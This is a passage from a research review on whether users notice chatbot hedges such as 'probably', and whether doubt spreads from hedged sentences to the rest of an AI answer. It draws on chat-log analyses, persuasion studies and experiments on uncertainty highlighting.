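A ratio of 1 would mean that users checked hedged answers as often, relative to accepting them, as they checked other answers. The statistical model also adjusted for topic, kind of request, answer length, point in the conversation and chatbot model. The ratio was 1.10 for checking (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.14) and 1.04 for challenging (1.01 to 1.07).

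An invented example shows how small these differences are. Suppose readers accept 710 of 1,000 unhedged answers, check 130 and challenge 160. If the two ratios hold, they would accept about 696 of 1,000 hedged answers, check 140 and challenge 163. Hedging is associated with a visible change in about 14 of 1,000 replies.

Other features of an answer had stronger associations with what users did next:

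| Feature of the answer | Ratio for checking | Ratio for challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggestion to check the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer or stated limit | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

The view that readers pass over hedges would predict this order, because a "may" is easier to overlook than a refusal. But a refusal also leaves users without what they asked for, which gives them another reason to push back.

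The results varied with the subject. In conversations that began with a request for practical guidance, which would include the question about rice, the ratios were 0.99 and 1.04, and neither differed significantly from 1. In technical help, users checked hedged answers slightly more (1.08) but challenged them less (0.86). A message such as "this might be a driver problem" gives a user less to contradict than a definite diagnosis. If that is why users challenged hedged answers less, they had noticed the hedges.

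These figures can't show whether hedges cause people to check. Chatbots may hedge more on difficult or disputed questions, and users might ask for sources on such questions even if they didn't notice the hedge. That would push the ratios above 1. Errors in detecting hedges would tend to move them closer to 1. A match also shows only that some sentence in the answer contained a hedge, and the user may have been replying to a different sentence.

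The records also don't show checking that readers do outside the chat. Biswas and Lin excluded answers with no reply, so the data omit anyone who read "probably", looked up the storage time on a food-safety site and didn't come back.

### What makes readers doubt a sentence

Readers may rely on cues other than hedges when deciding what to doubt. Mei and colleagues interviewed 12 readers for U-Lens, their tool for dealing with doubtful passages, and the readers gave reasons for each passage they marked as uncertain. They distrusted exact dates and figures, names and titles, vague wording, thin explanations and sentences crammed with details. They also noticed contradictions. One reader asked how something could have been first detected in 1968 when the text had said that people observed it in 1054.

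Other reasons for doubt came from the readers themselves. They doubted claims that conflicted with what they knew, and doubted whole passages when they knew too little to judge them. Some expected language models to invent precise details. Reading habits also played a part.

These reasons don't include the chatbot's own expressions of doubt. The closest is vague wording, which readers treated as a fault in the text rather than a clue to its reliability. They also tended to suspect precise claims, which a chatbot might well state without a hedge. These readers seem to have had their own ways of finding doubtful claims. However, the texts were biographies and accounts of historical events and scientific ideas, which may contain few hedges to notice.

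Mei and colleagues then tested U-Lens on 18 people. The tool marks and ranks doubtful words, sentences and passages, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. For comparison, participants also used a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. With each display, they could make five checks on a long answer before handing it to an imaginary teammate.

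| Average result | Labels on sentences | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on statements with no error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Correct verdicts on the statements checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The differences in wasted checks and in time were statistically significant, but the difference in correct verdicts was not. Some participants complained that the labels often marked too many sentences and left them to work out where to start. When a sentence had a low-confidence label, one participant wanted to know "what exactly are you questioning?" Thirteen of the 18 said that U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a birthplace.

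A label beside a sentence is easier to see than a "may" inside it, and these participants were looking for errors. Their trouble with the labels suggests that noticing a hedge wouldn't always help a reader much. But the experiment didn't include a version without cues or one with worded hedges, so it can't show how much labels or hedges help. U-Lens also combined ranking, explanation and advice, any of which could have caused the difference.

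### Doubt that leaves no trace

The main objection to the view that readers pass over hedges is that a reader can become less confident in a claim without doing anything visible. One of the 12 readers said that if a doubtful point didn't much affect his understanding of the text, he could "keep it in mind as uncertain" and read on. In the chat records, he would count as having accepted the answer.

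It may be sensible to move on from many hedged claims without checking them. Suppose "probably" lowers a reader's belief in the four-day claim from 80 to 65 on a scale of 100. She still thinks the claim is more likely true than false, and checking it takes time, so she asks her next question. Her doubt would show up in a chat record only if it were strong enough to make checking seem worthwhile. Many users could discount a hedged claim by 15 points and still change very few of their replies.

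A defender of the view can reply that silence isn't evidence of private doubt either. Users who carry on may have missed the hedge, or they may show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Length may also weaken the hedge, since longer explanations can make people more confident in an answer. To tell these possibilities apart, a study would need to include "probably" in half of the copies and ask readers, without warning, to rate the four-day claim after reading the whole answer. The eye-tracking studies and chat records did not include such a test.

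## The case that hedges lower trust in the whole answer

On the lowered-trust view, a hedged claim makes readers doubt the chatbot, and therefore everything else it wrote. For example, a chatbot might write that "refrigerated rice will probably keep for four days." How long leftovers keep is basic kitchen knowledge, so a reader may wonder how much a source that is unsure of it can know about spores and toxins.

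This reasoning can be sound. Suppose that out of 100 chatbots, 80 are good and get 90% of their plain claims right, while 20 are poor and get 60% right. Suppose also that a fifth of the good ones hedge the four-day claim and three fifths of the poor ones do. Then 16 good chatbots and 12 poor ones hedge it. A reader who sees the hedge, and can't tell which kind of chatbot she has, should put the chance that the plain sentence about frozen rice is right at

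*(16 × 0.9 + 12 × 0.6) / 28 ≈ 0.77*

If she sees no hedge, she has one of the other 72 chatbots, 64 good and 8 poor, and the same calculation gives 0.87. So the word "probably" lowers her confidence in an unrelated sentence by about ten points. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on assuming that ignorant sources hedge more than well-informed ones. Research on persuasion suggests that listeners often assume this.

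### Powerless language

In 1982 O'Barr, who had studied courtroom transcripts, described a "powerless" style of speech that he associated with people of low social status. Its markers include hedges, hesitations such as "um", and tag questions such as "isn't it?" Experimenters later gave people the same message in a powerful or a powerless style. The powerful version produced more favourable attitudes to the message, and people's opinions of the speaker and the arguments accounted for the difference. The view that hedges lower trust in the whole answer depends on this process, in which wording changes people's opinion of the speaker and that opinion changes how they judge the content.

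But a powerless style combines hedges with other habits, including hesitations such as "um", which chatbots don't usually write. Smith and colleagues found in 1998 that hesitations made experts less persuasive but made no difference for speakers of low or moderate expertise. If hedges work the same way, they would reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness more when readers regard it as an expert.

Hosman and Siltanen (2011), in *Hedges, Tag Questions, Message Processing, and Persuasion*, tested the effects of hedges, tag questions and argument quality. Tag questions and argument quality affected what people thought of the speaker and the message, and indirectly affected their attitudes. The summary of the results mentions no effect of hedges. Some of the harm that people attribute to powerless language may therefore come from markers other than hedges.

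Hedges seem to make a speaker look less knowledgeable. In *How authority affects social evaluations of negotiation words*, hedges lowered ratings of a speaker's knowledge at every level of authority, and boosters did not raise those ratings above the level for unmodified speech. If the same is true of chatbots, a chatbot that hedges one sentence can't undo the effect by adding "definitely" to the next.

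Some hedges make a worse impression than others. Durik and colleagues (2008) compared colloquial hedges such as "sort of" with professional ones such as "may". According to Gretton and Mastroianni, who review this literature, only the colloquial hedges gave people a worse impression of the communicator than no hedges did, and only among participants who scored low on scientific reasoning. Several other studies in their review found that words like "might" and "could" did not affect trust in sources who made claims about cancer, vaccines or masks. But Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that advisers who used "probably" sometimes made a worse impression, though the effect was fairly small.

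Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator* describes research by Oba, Berger and Boghrati that compared different kinds of hedges. Hedges were most persuasive when they suggested a high likelihood and expressed a personal perspective, because both made the communicator seem more confident. If so, "I think it will probably keep" should be more persuasive than "it might keep".

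The persuasion research mostly concerns people who are trying to win an argument or make an impression. A witness who says "sort of" may seem nervous or low-status, but a chatbot doesn't get nervous or have a social status. The finding about perceived knowledge is more likely to apply to chatbots, because readers do wonder how knowledgeable a chatbot is.

### Scientists who state their own limits

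If admitting doubt made a source look incompetent, scientists who point out weaknesses in their own studies should lose credibility. Jensen (2008) gave college students one of five news articles about cancer research, including research on whether eating lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes, can prevent prostate cancer. The articles contained either many caveats or very few, and the caveats came from either the scientist who did the research or a researcher not involved in it.

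When the scientist responsible stated the limits, students rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy, the opposite of what we would expect if hedges lowered trust. Their ratings of expertise did not change. Readers probably take it as a sign of honesty when a scientist points out a flaw in her own work, because she has little to gain by doing so, but see it only as criticism when an outsider mentions the same flaw.

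Ratcliff, Jensen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with four articles and participants recruited in shopping malls. This time, caveats from the scientist who did the study raised the credibility of the journalist but not of the scientist. The benefit to the scientist may therefore be fragile or depend on the audience. Gretton and Mastroianni suggest that people with more formal education may accept caveats more readily. Scientists who stated their study's limits did not lose trust in either experiment.

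Even companies can sometimes hedge without losing trust. In *How message appeals and prior product use influence information processing, risk perceptions*, VanDyke, Lee and colleagues (2023) put hedges into half of their messages promoting genetic tests. Among people who had used such a test before, the hedges tended to increase trust in the message. They may have known enough about the tests to see that the hedges were fair.

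One exception is a German study by Dries and colleagues (2021), in which a scientist discussed an estimate that 13% of people develop long COVID and called the result "of limited significance". Participants trusted this scientist less than one who did not hedge. Gretton and Mastroianni suspect that the wording was too strong, and it is close to an instruction to ignore the number. However, separate ratings of the scientist's competence, integrity and benevolence did not fall.

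Han and colleagues (2018) showed people in Spain information about an imaginary flu outbreak and a vaccine, supposedly from the director of the health ministry. Uncertain language lowered trust in the ministry, even when people were reminded that no one has perfect knowledge of health risks. The ministry was speaking as an authority in a crisis, when people may want firm instructions more than candour. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to eat four-day-old rice may also want a firm answer.

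Doubt also tends to lower trust more when it comes from disagreement. Iles and colleagues (2022) gave people conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer. The conflict lowered trust in scientists, and it did so more when researchers or findings disagreed than when a single source had changed its advice. A chatbot that writes "Health agencies in different countries give different storage times" is reporting a disagreement. Readers might blame the agencies and not the chatbot, but the red-meat study couldn't test this because it had no separate messenger reporting the conflict.

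### Doubt in words and doubt in numbers

People can express doubt about a figure with a sentence such as "There is some uncertainty around this estimate", or with a range. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) and Kerr and colleagues (2023) compared the two. Gretton and Mastroianni conclude from these studies that people may trust both the number and its source less when they see the sentence than when they see a range or no mention of uncertainty, though the effects were fairly small.

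According to Teigen and Juanchich, however, people in the 2020 study doubted only the number and trusted the source no less. If they are right, the result supports the discounting view.

A range probably does better because it limits the doubt. "Some uncertainty" about an estimate of four days could mean a few hours or a week, and the reader has to guess which. "Three to five days" answers the question and suggests that the writer knows how far off the estimate could be.

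When people estimated quantities such as the calories in food, they relied more on another person's estimate if it was a narrow range than if it was a wide range or a single figure (Du and colleagues, 2024). Longman and colleagues (2012) found that sources were generally less credible when they gave a range for the risk of side effects from an acne drug than when they gave a single figure. A fairly narrow range lowered the credibility of a drug company but not of a local doctor, so the effect of expressing doubt depends partly on what people already think of the source.

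### Marking doubtful words in AI advice

The best evidence that hedges lower trust in a whole answer from an AI comes from an experiment with coloured words. In *To Rely or Not to Rely*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 American crowdworkers and gave them two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each participant answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers arranged for the advice to be correct about half the time.

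One group saw the advice unchanged, and another saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw it with colours on the words to which the model had given a low probability. Red marked words with a probability below about 37% as "uncertain", and pink marked those between about 37% and 61% as "slightly uncertain". A fourth group got advice that implied the answer without stating it. Bo and colleagues analysed only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice, since only those required a choice between the two.

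| Advice on the logic questions | Switched to correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With coloured words | 52% | 62% |

The colours increased participants' resistance to wrong advice by a statistically significant 18 points, but the share who switched to correct advice fell by 14 points. On the lowered-trust view, participants rejected more good advice along with the bad because the colours made them doubt everything. However, the fall was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.1), so the logic questions alone don't establish that the colours caused it.

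Participants also estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar, a task that can show partial trust. Someone who guesses 300, reads advice of 400 and settles on 350 has moved halfway, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. When the advice was better than the participant's own guess, 47% of those who saw it plain adopted it almost completely (a weight above 0.99), compared with 30% of those who saw it with colours, a significant drop. The colours made people follow good advice less fully, but almost everyone still moved at least slightly towards the better number (91% with plain advice and 93% with colours).

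The final ratings fit the lowered-trust view better. Participants who had seen colours rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain group did, and said it did less to make them confident. The disclaimer significantly lowered only the helpfulness rating. So a warning about the whole answer hurt its ratings less than marks on particular words did, even though the marks should have shown readers which parts to doubt and which to believe.

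The colours may have been a poor guide to which claims were doubtful. A model can give a word a low probability because several others would have fitted equally well, and such a word turns red even if the claim is true. Participants saw red and pink words scattered through an argument without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Bo and colleagues suspect that their highlighting created too much uncertainty, and suggest also marking very certain words in green. A hedge such as "probably" is less conspicuous and usually applies to a claim that the reader can identify.

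Worded hedges seem to lower trust in a chatbot less, since "I'm not sure, but" hardly changed ratings of its trustworthiness in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

The disclaimer result also fits poorly with the lowered-trust view. The disclaimer cast doubt on the whole answer, but participants did not become less willing to follow correct advice. With the disclaimer, they followed correct advice 1.62 times as often as wrong advice, compared with 1.17 times for plain advice, a significant improvement. Perhaps the reminder to check made people return to the question, while the colours kept their attention on the text of the advice. The improvement did not appear in the jar task, and people who see the same disclaimer every day may stop noticing it.

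### Hedged explanations of a moral judgement

*Critical or Compliant?* tested hedges that ran through a whole explanation. Each of 800 American crowdworkers saw a picture and a short description of an everyday situation, followed by an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the action was morally acceptable. The researchers counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority opinion of human judges, and half of them did. The reasoning was either sound or had one of three faults: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. GPT-4 then adjusted the wording to sound confident, neutral or hedged.

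Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review.

| Verdict and tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 31.2% | 4.97 | 3.54 |
| Correct, neutral | 38.3% | 5.11 | 3.58 |
| Correct, hedged | 36.4% | 5.16 | 3.60 |
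| Incorrect, confident | 52.0% | 2.46 | 1.76 |
| Incorrect, neutral | 62.3% | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| Incorrect, hedged | 61.5% | 2.42 | 1.67 |

Trust in the system barely changes with hedging, though it should be lowest in the hedged rows if hedges made readers doubt the system. For correct verdicts, trust is highest in the hedged row, by a very slight margin. For incorrect verdicts, it is 0.11 points lower in the hedged row than in the neutral row, on a seven-point scale. Agreement also barely changes.

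Tone did affect whether people reported errors. Participants who read confident explanations reported fewer errors than those who read hedged or neutral ones, especially when the fault was a missing step. Hedged and neutral explanations led to about the same rate of reporting. A revised version of the paper gives overall rates of 50.4% for hedged, 47.0% for neutral and 40.5% for confident explanations. Hedged is slightly ahead of neutral in this version but was slightly behind in the earlier one, so the difference between those two is too unstable to rely on.

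The quality of the reasoning had much larger effects than its tone. When the verdict was correct and the reasoning sound, only 4% of participants reported an error, and trust averaged 4.45. Faulty reasoning lowered trust to between 3.02 and 3.72. But when sound reasoning supported an incorrect verdict, trust was only 1.97, and 27% of participants reported an error that wasn't there. Participants mostly trusted the system when it agreed with them, and the correlation between agreement and trust was 0.82.

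This limits how well the experiment's results apply to the rice answer. Most adults have their own opinion on whether an action is wrong, so they can judge the system by its verdict and have little need to study its tone. Someone who doesn't know how long rice keeps can't judge the answer that way, and may look to the wording for clues about whether it is reliable. The neutral explanations were also mildly hedged, so the effect of hedging may look smaller than it is. The table also combines sound and faulty reasoning, so some of the errors participants reported were false alarms.

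### What a hedge suggests about its source

The results conflict less if some readers expect good sources to hedge more and others expect poor sources to. In the example of the 100 chatbots, the poor ones hedged more often than the good ones. With the two rates swapped, three fifths of the good chatbots hedge the four-day claim and only a fifth of the poor ones do. That makes 48 good chatbots and 4 poor ones that hedge, so the chance that the frozen-rice sentence is right is 0.88 with the hedge and 0.80 without it. The hedge now makes the rest of the answer *more* believable, because it suggests that the source knows the limits of its knowledge.

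People probably apply the first assumption to a nervous witness and the second to a careful scientist. Jensen's readers had good reason to see the scientist as careful, since she was describing her own study and gave specific reasons for doubt. A writer who just says "sort of" gives none. Readers could apply either assumption to a chatbot. Someone who thinks of it as a reference work may expect a definite answer about how long rice keeps, while someone who has caught it making up facts may be relieved to see it express doubt. Trust can also fall a little further when a confident answer turns out to be wrong than when a hedged one does.

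Readers may also think a hedge has nothing to do with how much the writer knows. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people hedge to seem modest or to avoid giving offence. Doctors may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients often recognise the understatement. A reader who attributes a chatbot's hedges to politeness has no reason to take them as a sign of ignorance.

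Much of the remaining conflict comes from researchers measuring different things. VanDyke and colleagues cite work in which disclosing a flaw made a scientist seem less expert but also more honest and well-meaning. A single question about trust mixes these judgements, so a loss on one can cancel a gain on the other. The study of authority measured perceived knowledge and found harm, while Jensen measured trustworthiness and found a benefit, and both results could be true of the same speaker.

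If someone deciding whether to eat the rice thinks the chatbot is honest, she has a reason to believe its unhedged sentences, since it would presumably have hedged them if it had doubts. But if she also thinks it is ignorant, she has a reason to doubt those sentences, because it may not know which of its claims are wrong. Ratings of the chatbot or of a whole answer can't show which reason has more effect on what she believes.

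## Whether doubt stays with the hedged sentence

A reader who sees "probably" in the sentence about refrigerated rice may also change how much she believes the unhedged sentences around it. She could believe them as much as before, doubt them too, or believe them more because the chatbot did not hedge them. Her reaction depends on what she concludes about the chatbot from the hedge.

### What each pattern predicts

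Suppose 80 of every 100 claims a chatbot makes are true. It hedges 20 of the 100, and only 10 of those are true. Of the 80 unhedged claims, 70 (87.5%) are true. A reader who knew this would be 50% confident in a hedged claim and 87.5% confident in an unhedged one.

Regular users may already assume that a chatbot hedges when it is unsure. If so, their belief in every claim would be 87.5 in an answer without hedges. When the chatbot adds "probably" to one sentence, their belief in that claim would drop to 50, but they would have no reason to revise their belief in the others.

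A reader who has never noticed a chatbot hedging would start by judging every claim 80% likely to be true. When she sees a hedge, she learns that this chatbot marks its doubts, so she lowers the hedged claim to 50% and raises the plain ones to 87.5%, because they now seem to have been checked. Her average across all the claims is still 80%, so she has learned only which claims are more likely to be wrong.

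Doubt spreads to the rest of the answer if a reader takes the hedge as a sign of a poor source. She might decide that only 65 of the chatbot's 100 claims are true, without thinking the hedged claim any less likely to be true than the others. Her confidence in every sentence then falls from 80% to 65%.

| What the reader concludes | Hedged claim | Plain claim | Local discount | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
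| Nothing new about the chatbot | 87.5 → 50 | 87.5 → 87.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| It marks its doubts | 80 → 50 | 80 → 87.5 | 30 | −7.5 |
| It is a poor source | 80 → 65 | 80 → 65 | 15 | 15 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that doubt stays with the hedged sentence only if readers already expect hedges. They also show that spillover near zero would be ambiguous. A reader might lose some faith in the chatbot but also think its plain sentences safer than before, and the two changes would cancel out. Or half the readers might believe the plain sentences more and half might believe them less. The average belief in those sentences would then stay the same, but individual ratings would spread further apart, so a researcher should check both the average and the spread.

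### When unmarked claims look checked

The clearest evidence that marking some claims can make unmarked ones more credible comes from news headlines. After the 2016 US election, Facebook began putting the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on some false stories. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested this warning on 5,271 Americans, who rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw the same headlines with warnings on six of the false ones. Comparing the two groups' ratings of the other 18 headlines shows whether the warnings also affected headlines that didn't carry them.

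The warnings modestly lowered belief in the headlines that carried them. They also made untagged headlines seem somewhat more accurate, whether true or false, which Pennycook and colleagues call the implied truth effect. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a warning on some content leads people to think, to some extent, that the rest "might have been checked and verified".

Their mathematical model shows that this can be a reasonable inference. Suppose a reader thinks that half of all headlines are true, and that fact-checkers examine a share *c* of them, make no mistakes, and tag every false one they find. Her belief in an untagged headline should then be

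*0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − c)) = 1 / (2 − c)*

A reader's belief that an untagged headline is true rises from 50% to 53% if she thinks fact-checkers examine a tenth of all headlines, and to 67% if she thinks they examine half. The full model allows for mistakes by fact-checkers, and untagged headlines still gain credibility.

The model also predicts that the effect will disappear if fact-checkers tag the true headlines they have verified, because a missing tag would then mean only that nobody had checked. Pennycook and colleagues tested this by asking 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When some false headlines carried a "FALSE" tag, people became more willing to share the untagged ones. When some true headlines also carried a "TRUE" tag, this increase gave way to a slight decrease. Many participants who saw only "FALSE" tags said they thought fact-checkers had verified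 the untagged headlines, but far fewer of those who saw both tags said so. The study measured willingness to share rather than belief, but the result supports the explanation.

The effect could be larger for hedges than for headlines. Fact-checkers can examine only a small part of the news, but a reader may assume that a chatbot assesses every sentence it writes, which would put *c* close to 1. One woman whom Warren and colleagues interviewed made a similar assumption, taking high confidence to mean that the AI had double-checked its answer so that she wouldn't need to. She was talking about an explicit label, though, which a plain sentence doesn't have.

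Signs of support can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had a language model highlight the facts from a question that it used in its answer. The highlights helped people with limited time recognise correct answers, but also tended to make them think wrong answers were right.

There are also reasons to expect hedges to have a smaller effect than warnings on headlines, or the opposite effect. In the headline experiments, outside fact-checkers put the warnings on headlines from many publishers, so a warning on one story gave readers little reason to distrust the publisher of the next. In a chatbot's answer, the same source writes the hedged and the plain sentences, so a hedge can lower trust in both. This shared source is the main reason to expect doubt to spread, and the headline experiments lacked it.

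A warning tag is also much easier to notice than "probably" in the middle of a sentence. Readers who overlook the hedges can't conclude anything from their absence elsewhere. If readers already expect chatbots to hedge when unsure, they won't learn anything new about the unhedged sentences from seeing a hedge.

Obvious marks on doubtful passages don't always make readers less careful with the unmarked text. Some participants who used U-Lens, Mei and colleagues' tool for marking such passages, kept looking for problems it might have missed, which they found to be extra work. But Mei and colleagues warn that people who use the tool may read the unmarked parts less carefully.

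A chatbot could try to copy the "TRUE" tag by adding words such as "certainly" to its best-supported claims. Readers might then stop treating plain sentences as vetted. But people sometimes take a claim of certainty as a hint that somebody disagrees, so "certainly" could weaken the claims it was meant to support.

### Judgments of single claims

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, came closer to measuring whether readers believe individual claims in AI answers. They asked 148 employees of IBM, their own company, to imagine they were journalists writing about little-known people. Each participant read four AI-written biographies, averaging about 150 words and 34 facts each. Human annotators had found that 43% of the facts were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct, and they could follow a link to Wikipedia.

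Participants saw one of five versions. One version made doubtful facts vague, changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s".

| Version of the biography | Correct judgments | Trust in the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 3.22 |
| Wrong facts highlighted in orange | 66% | 3.23 |
| Right facts highlighted in blue | 78% | 3.31 |
| Wrong facts removed | 86% | 3.87 |
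| Wrong facts made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

In Do and Geyer's study, the five groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected correct statements, which had no highlight (*p* = 0.16). Participants should have rejected more of these statements if doubt had spread from the orange passages, and fewer if unmarked facts had looked vetted.

But the groups were too small to rule out either kind of spillover. The orange group's 29 members made 116 judgments in all, probably about half of them on correct statements. If people accept around 80% of correct statements, two groups of that size would have to differ by roughly 15 percentage points for the gap to stand out from chance. A spillover of five points would almost certainly have gone unnoticed.

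The orange highlights accurately marked the wrong facts but did surprisingly little to help participants judge them. Participants who saw the highlights made fewer correct judgments than those who read the unchanged text, although this difference was not significant. They also accepted significantly more false statements than participants who read the vague version. That comparison favours the vague version, because its readers never saw the false claims in the biography and so had less reason to accept them. Even so, conspicuously marking a claim evidently doesn't guarantee that readers will reject it.

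Trust in the system was the same with orange highlights as without them, which counts against the lowered-trust view. Removing errors or making them vague raised trust significantly. Making an error vague resembles changing "four days" to "about four days", but the looser wording may not be the reason trust rose. The vague biographies contained fewer errors than the originals, and participants rated them as more correct, so people may have trusted the system more because its answers were better.

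In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) recorded what people did with each small piece of AI-written code. Thirty programmers each corrected three short programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model. One program had no highlights, another had highlights on tokens (words, symbols or fragments of code) to which the model had given a low probability, and the third had highlights on tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed.

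With highlights based on earlier edits, the programmers kept 35.3% of the highlighted tokens and 87.1% of the others. In code without highlights, they kept 79.3% of all tokens. This difference doesn't necessarily show that the highlights made unmarked code seem safer, because the 79.3% includes the faulty tokens, which programmers would often have changed without any help.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The averages imply that about 23% of the tokens had a highlight. Suppose programmers kept 53% of those same tokens when they had no highlight. Then they must have kept about 87% of the rest, because

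*0.23 × 53% + 0.77 × 87.1% ≈ 79.3%*

In that case the highlights would have had no effect on the unmarked code. It is plausible that programmers kept fewer than 53% of the faulty tokens, since most of the earlier group had changed them. If so, the highlights would have led programmers to change more of the unmarked code. The published averages fit all three patterns.

The experiment shows that the placement of highlights matters. Highlights based on the model's probabilities often fell on correct code, such as the words "class" and "return". Programmers kept 73.9% of the highlighted tokens and 80.9% of the rest, a much smaller gap than with highlights based on earlier edits. They also took about a minute longer (9.58 minutes against 8.61). If a chatbot hedges sound claims as often as doubtful ones, readers who check a few of the hedged claims may likewise stop treating them differently.

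Programmers could run their code to find out whether a highlighted token was wrong, so their edits depended on what they tested as well as what they believed. Most readers of the rice answer can only check it by waiting to see whether they get sick.

### Verdicts on the whole answer

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) found that marking parts of an AI answer raised readers' trust in the system that wrote it, although trust should have fallen if the marks spread doubt. In two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees, participants compared an answer with a source text that they were told to treat as accurate. They rated their trust in the system on a seven-point scale, first for the answer without marks and then for six marked versions. Some versions coloured every word or phrase from red to green according to how well it matched the source, some coloured only the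 parts that matched poorly, and some added the match scores as numbers.

In the first experiment, which used an answer about Beyoncé's films, average trust was 2.63 without marks and between 3.21 and 3.62 in the six versions with marks. All six increases were significant. In the second, which used medical and workplace questions, trust was 2.75 without marks, and five of the six marked versions raised it significantly. Trust was highest, at 3.67, in the version with a colour on every phrase.

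These participants were in an unusual position because about half of the Beyoncé answer was wrong and the source beside it showed them where. When the marks then appeared on errors they had already found, they had reason to think better of the system. But 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had initially rated the answer as fairly accurate, and their trust fell when they saw the marks.

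Some of that fall may be due to chance, because people who give an unusually high rating tend to give a more typical one next time. But someone who asks a chatbot about leftover rice has no source text beside the answer, so she is probably more like the 17 people than the 87 who had already noticed that the answer was poor.

Colouring every part of an answer is similar to adding "TRUE" tags to headlines, because readers can see that the system has assessed the good parts too. When only the doubtful parts are coloured, readers might believe the rest more if unmarked text looks vetted. Do and colleagues compared the two styles, asking people how much they trusted the system, how easy the answer was to check, and which design they preferred. Full colouring scored higher on trust in the second experiment (3.50 against 3.28), but there was no significant difference in the first. None of these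 questions measured what readers believed about the uncoloured phrases.

Villavicencio and colleagues compared uncertainty marks that covered different amounts of text. Their 192 participants, in four groups of 48, each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. All four groups read the same AI answers, half of which were right. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last saw uncertain words shaded in red and could adjust how uncertain a word had to be before it was shaded.

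| Display of uncertainty | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 3.58 | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 3.50 | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 3.44 | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Colour on each word | 73.0% | 3.62 | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Only colouring the words changed agreement significantly, and it raised it. If red words had made people doubt the whole answer, agreement should have fallen. Perhaps the words without much colour looked safe. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly suggest that colours on words provide "local reassurance". But they asked only about confidence in the whole answer, which did not differ significantly between the groups.

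Participants who saw coloured words agreed more often than those who saw no uncertainty, both with right answers (88.6% against 82.7%) and with wrong ones (57.3% against 51.7%). The two effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out, and none of the displays changed it significantly.

Coloured words had a different effect in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, where they made people more likely to resist wrong advice and perhaps right advice too. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites the study as evidence that such measures can change how much people rely on advice overall without helping them tell good advice from bad.

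Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Bo and colleagues asked participants to solve logic questions alone before seeing the advice, so they already had an answer to defend. The medical questions were too hard for most laypeople to answer unaided. Bo and colleagues also fixed the cut-offs for their colours, whereas Villavicencio and colleagues let participants reduce the number of highlighted words.

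Participants in the medical experiment also disagreed about what the colours were for. Some used them to decide where to look, and others dismissed them as "visual noise". One wanted to double-check when "a lot of red-marked words" appeared. That person was judging the whole answer by the number of marks, so the number may matter as well as the position. If one sentence in ten is hedged, a reader might doubt only that sentence, but if six are hedged, she might distrust the entire answer.

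Scores on reasoning steps mainly led participants to check less. Link-clicking fell from 55.7% to 31.8% of questions, and web searches fell from 34.2% to 24.7%. Some participants may have treated the scores as a check, which would be another way of relying on the AI.

The paper reports inconsistent click rates for this group. The text gives 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, but these average about 16%, half the overall rate of 31.8%. A table gives 20.2% and 36.6%, which fit the overall rate better. Both pairs show that participants clicked less when the AI was right, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

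Scores for steps and for whole answers also lowered participants' confidence in their own final answers, but did not significantly change their confidence in the AI's. The doubt seems to have spread to the participants' own judgment. Someone who sees a hedge in the rice answer might feel less sure of her decision to eat the rice without thinking any less of the chatbot.

Each group in this experiment saw a different kind of display, so differences between groups could come from the size of the marked unit or from its appearance. For example, a diagram may discourage clicking because it takes time to study, whatever scores it contains. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own display in practice. That makes their comparison realistic but harder to apply to hedges, which are part of the sentence itself.

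### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have measured how much readers believe each sentence of an AI answer when only some of the sentences are hedged in words. The studies of AI answers in this section used colours, scores, deletions or vaguer facts instead. The headline experiments measured spillover properly, but they used warnings from outside fact-checkers. The size and direction of spillover from worded hedges are therefore unknown.

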